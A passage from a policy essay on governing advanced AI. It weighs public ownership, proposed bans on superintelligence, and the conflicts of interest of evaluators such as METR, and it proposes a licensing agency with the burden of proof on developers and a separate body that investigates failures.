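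**Public ownership.** A government could buy a developer, or several could build a joint laboratory, as European countries did for physics with CERN. Managers would answer to ministers, who answer to voters, and shareholders would no longer profit from haste. But governments have their own reasons to hurry. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

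The American government once owned an entire dangerous technology. From 1946 its Atomic Energy Commission controlled all the country's nuclear material, and it told people downwind of its Nevada bomb tests that the fallout was not dangerous. In 1984 a federal judge found the government negligent for failing to warn them properly, but an appeals court overturned the ruling three years later because the tests were a policy decision. Congress split up the commission in 1974, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A publicly owned AI laboratory would therefore need a separate regulator at least as much as a private one does. It would also have to compete with private developers unless the law stopped them, and buying out Anthropic's shareholders alone would cost more than $1 trillion.

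In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Thousands of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. The call puts the burden of proof on the builders, as a licence would, but doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agree and how to measure public support.

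Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have since proposed a permanent American ban on superintelligent AI. Under their bill, the state would hold developers responsible for attempting to build such a system, however careful they were. Officials would still have to recognise the attempt before training finished. Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build superintelligent AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, and asks whether he would want a pause that included every country. The question is fair, because if Amodei would still oppose such a pause, competition with China is not his decisive reason.

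### Who should declare readiness

Developers know the most about their systems and have the most to gain from a declaration that society is ready. Governments want their own companies to win, and a minister who has approved a system will be slow to admit a mistake. Evaluators look more neutral but could be biased in either direction. METR, for example, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access and computing credits, which it also uses for its own research. An evaluator who offends a company could lose both. Evaluators could also be biased toward finding danger, since donors pay them to look for it.

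Anthropic's risk report, which METR reviewed in November, shows why it matters who decides whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further after reading her colleagues' report, writing that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. Both sides had seen the private data and were apparently arguing in good faith, but without an outside referee, the company's reading of its own rule prevails.

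Letting AI companies choose their own evaluators is risky. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities picked and paid the agencies that rated those securities. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. A public body could instead assign evaluators to AI companies and pay them from a levy on the whole industry, so that no evaluator's income or access would depend on pleasing one developer.

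Even then, nobody should declare society ready in general. The judgement has several parts, and different people are suited to each. Legislators should decide how much risk is acceptable, because that is a question of values and they are accountable to the people who would bear the risk. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim for less than one serious core accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. No one can yet measure the risk from an AI system that precisely, but setting a limit would at least make clear how far the evidence is from showing that a system meets it.

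Evaluators should report whether the evidence shows that the system meets that limit. An agency that is not responsible for promoting AI should then grant or refuse permission for that one system for a fixed period, with the burden of proof on the developer. When something goes wrong, a separate body should investigate, because the agency may have contributed to the failure. Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation in 1975 for that reason.

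Some developers may never meet the burden of proof, and critics will call that a ban in effect. For a system that could permanently escape human control, refusal would be correct until the evidence improves. For less dangerous systems, the agency should have to give reasons and set a deadline for its decision, so that it can't refuse by doing nothing.

The United States has no such agency, and only Congress can give one the power to refuse. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027 and that their leaders want a bill. Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.
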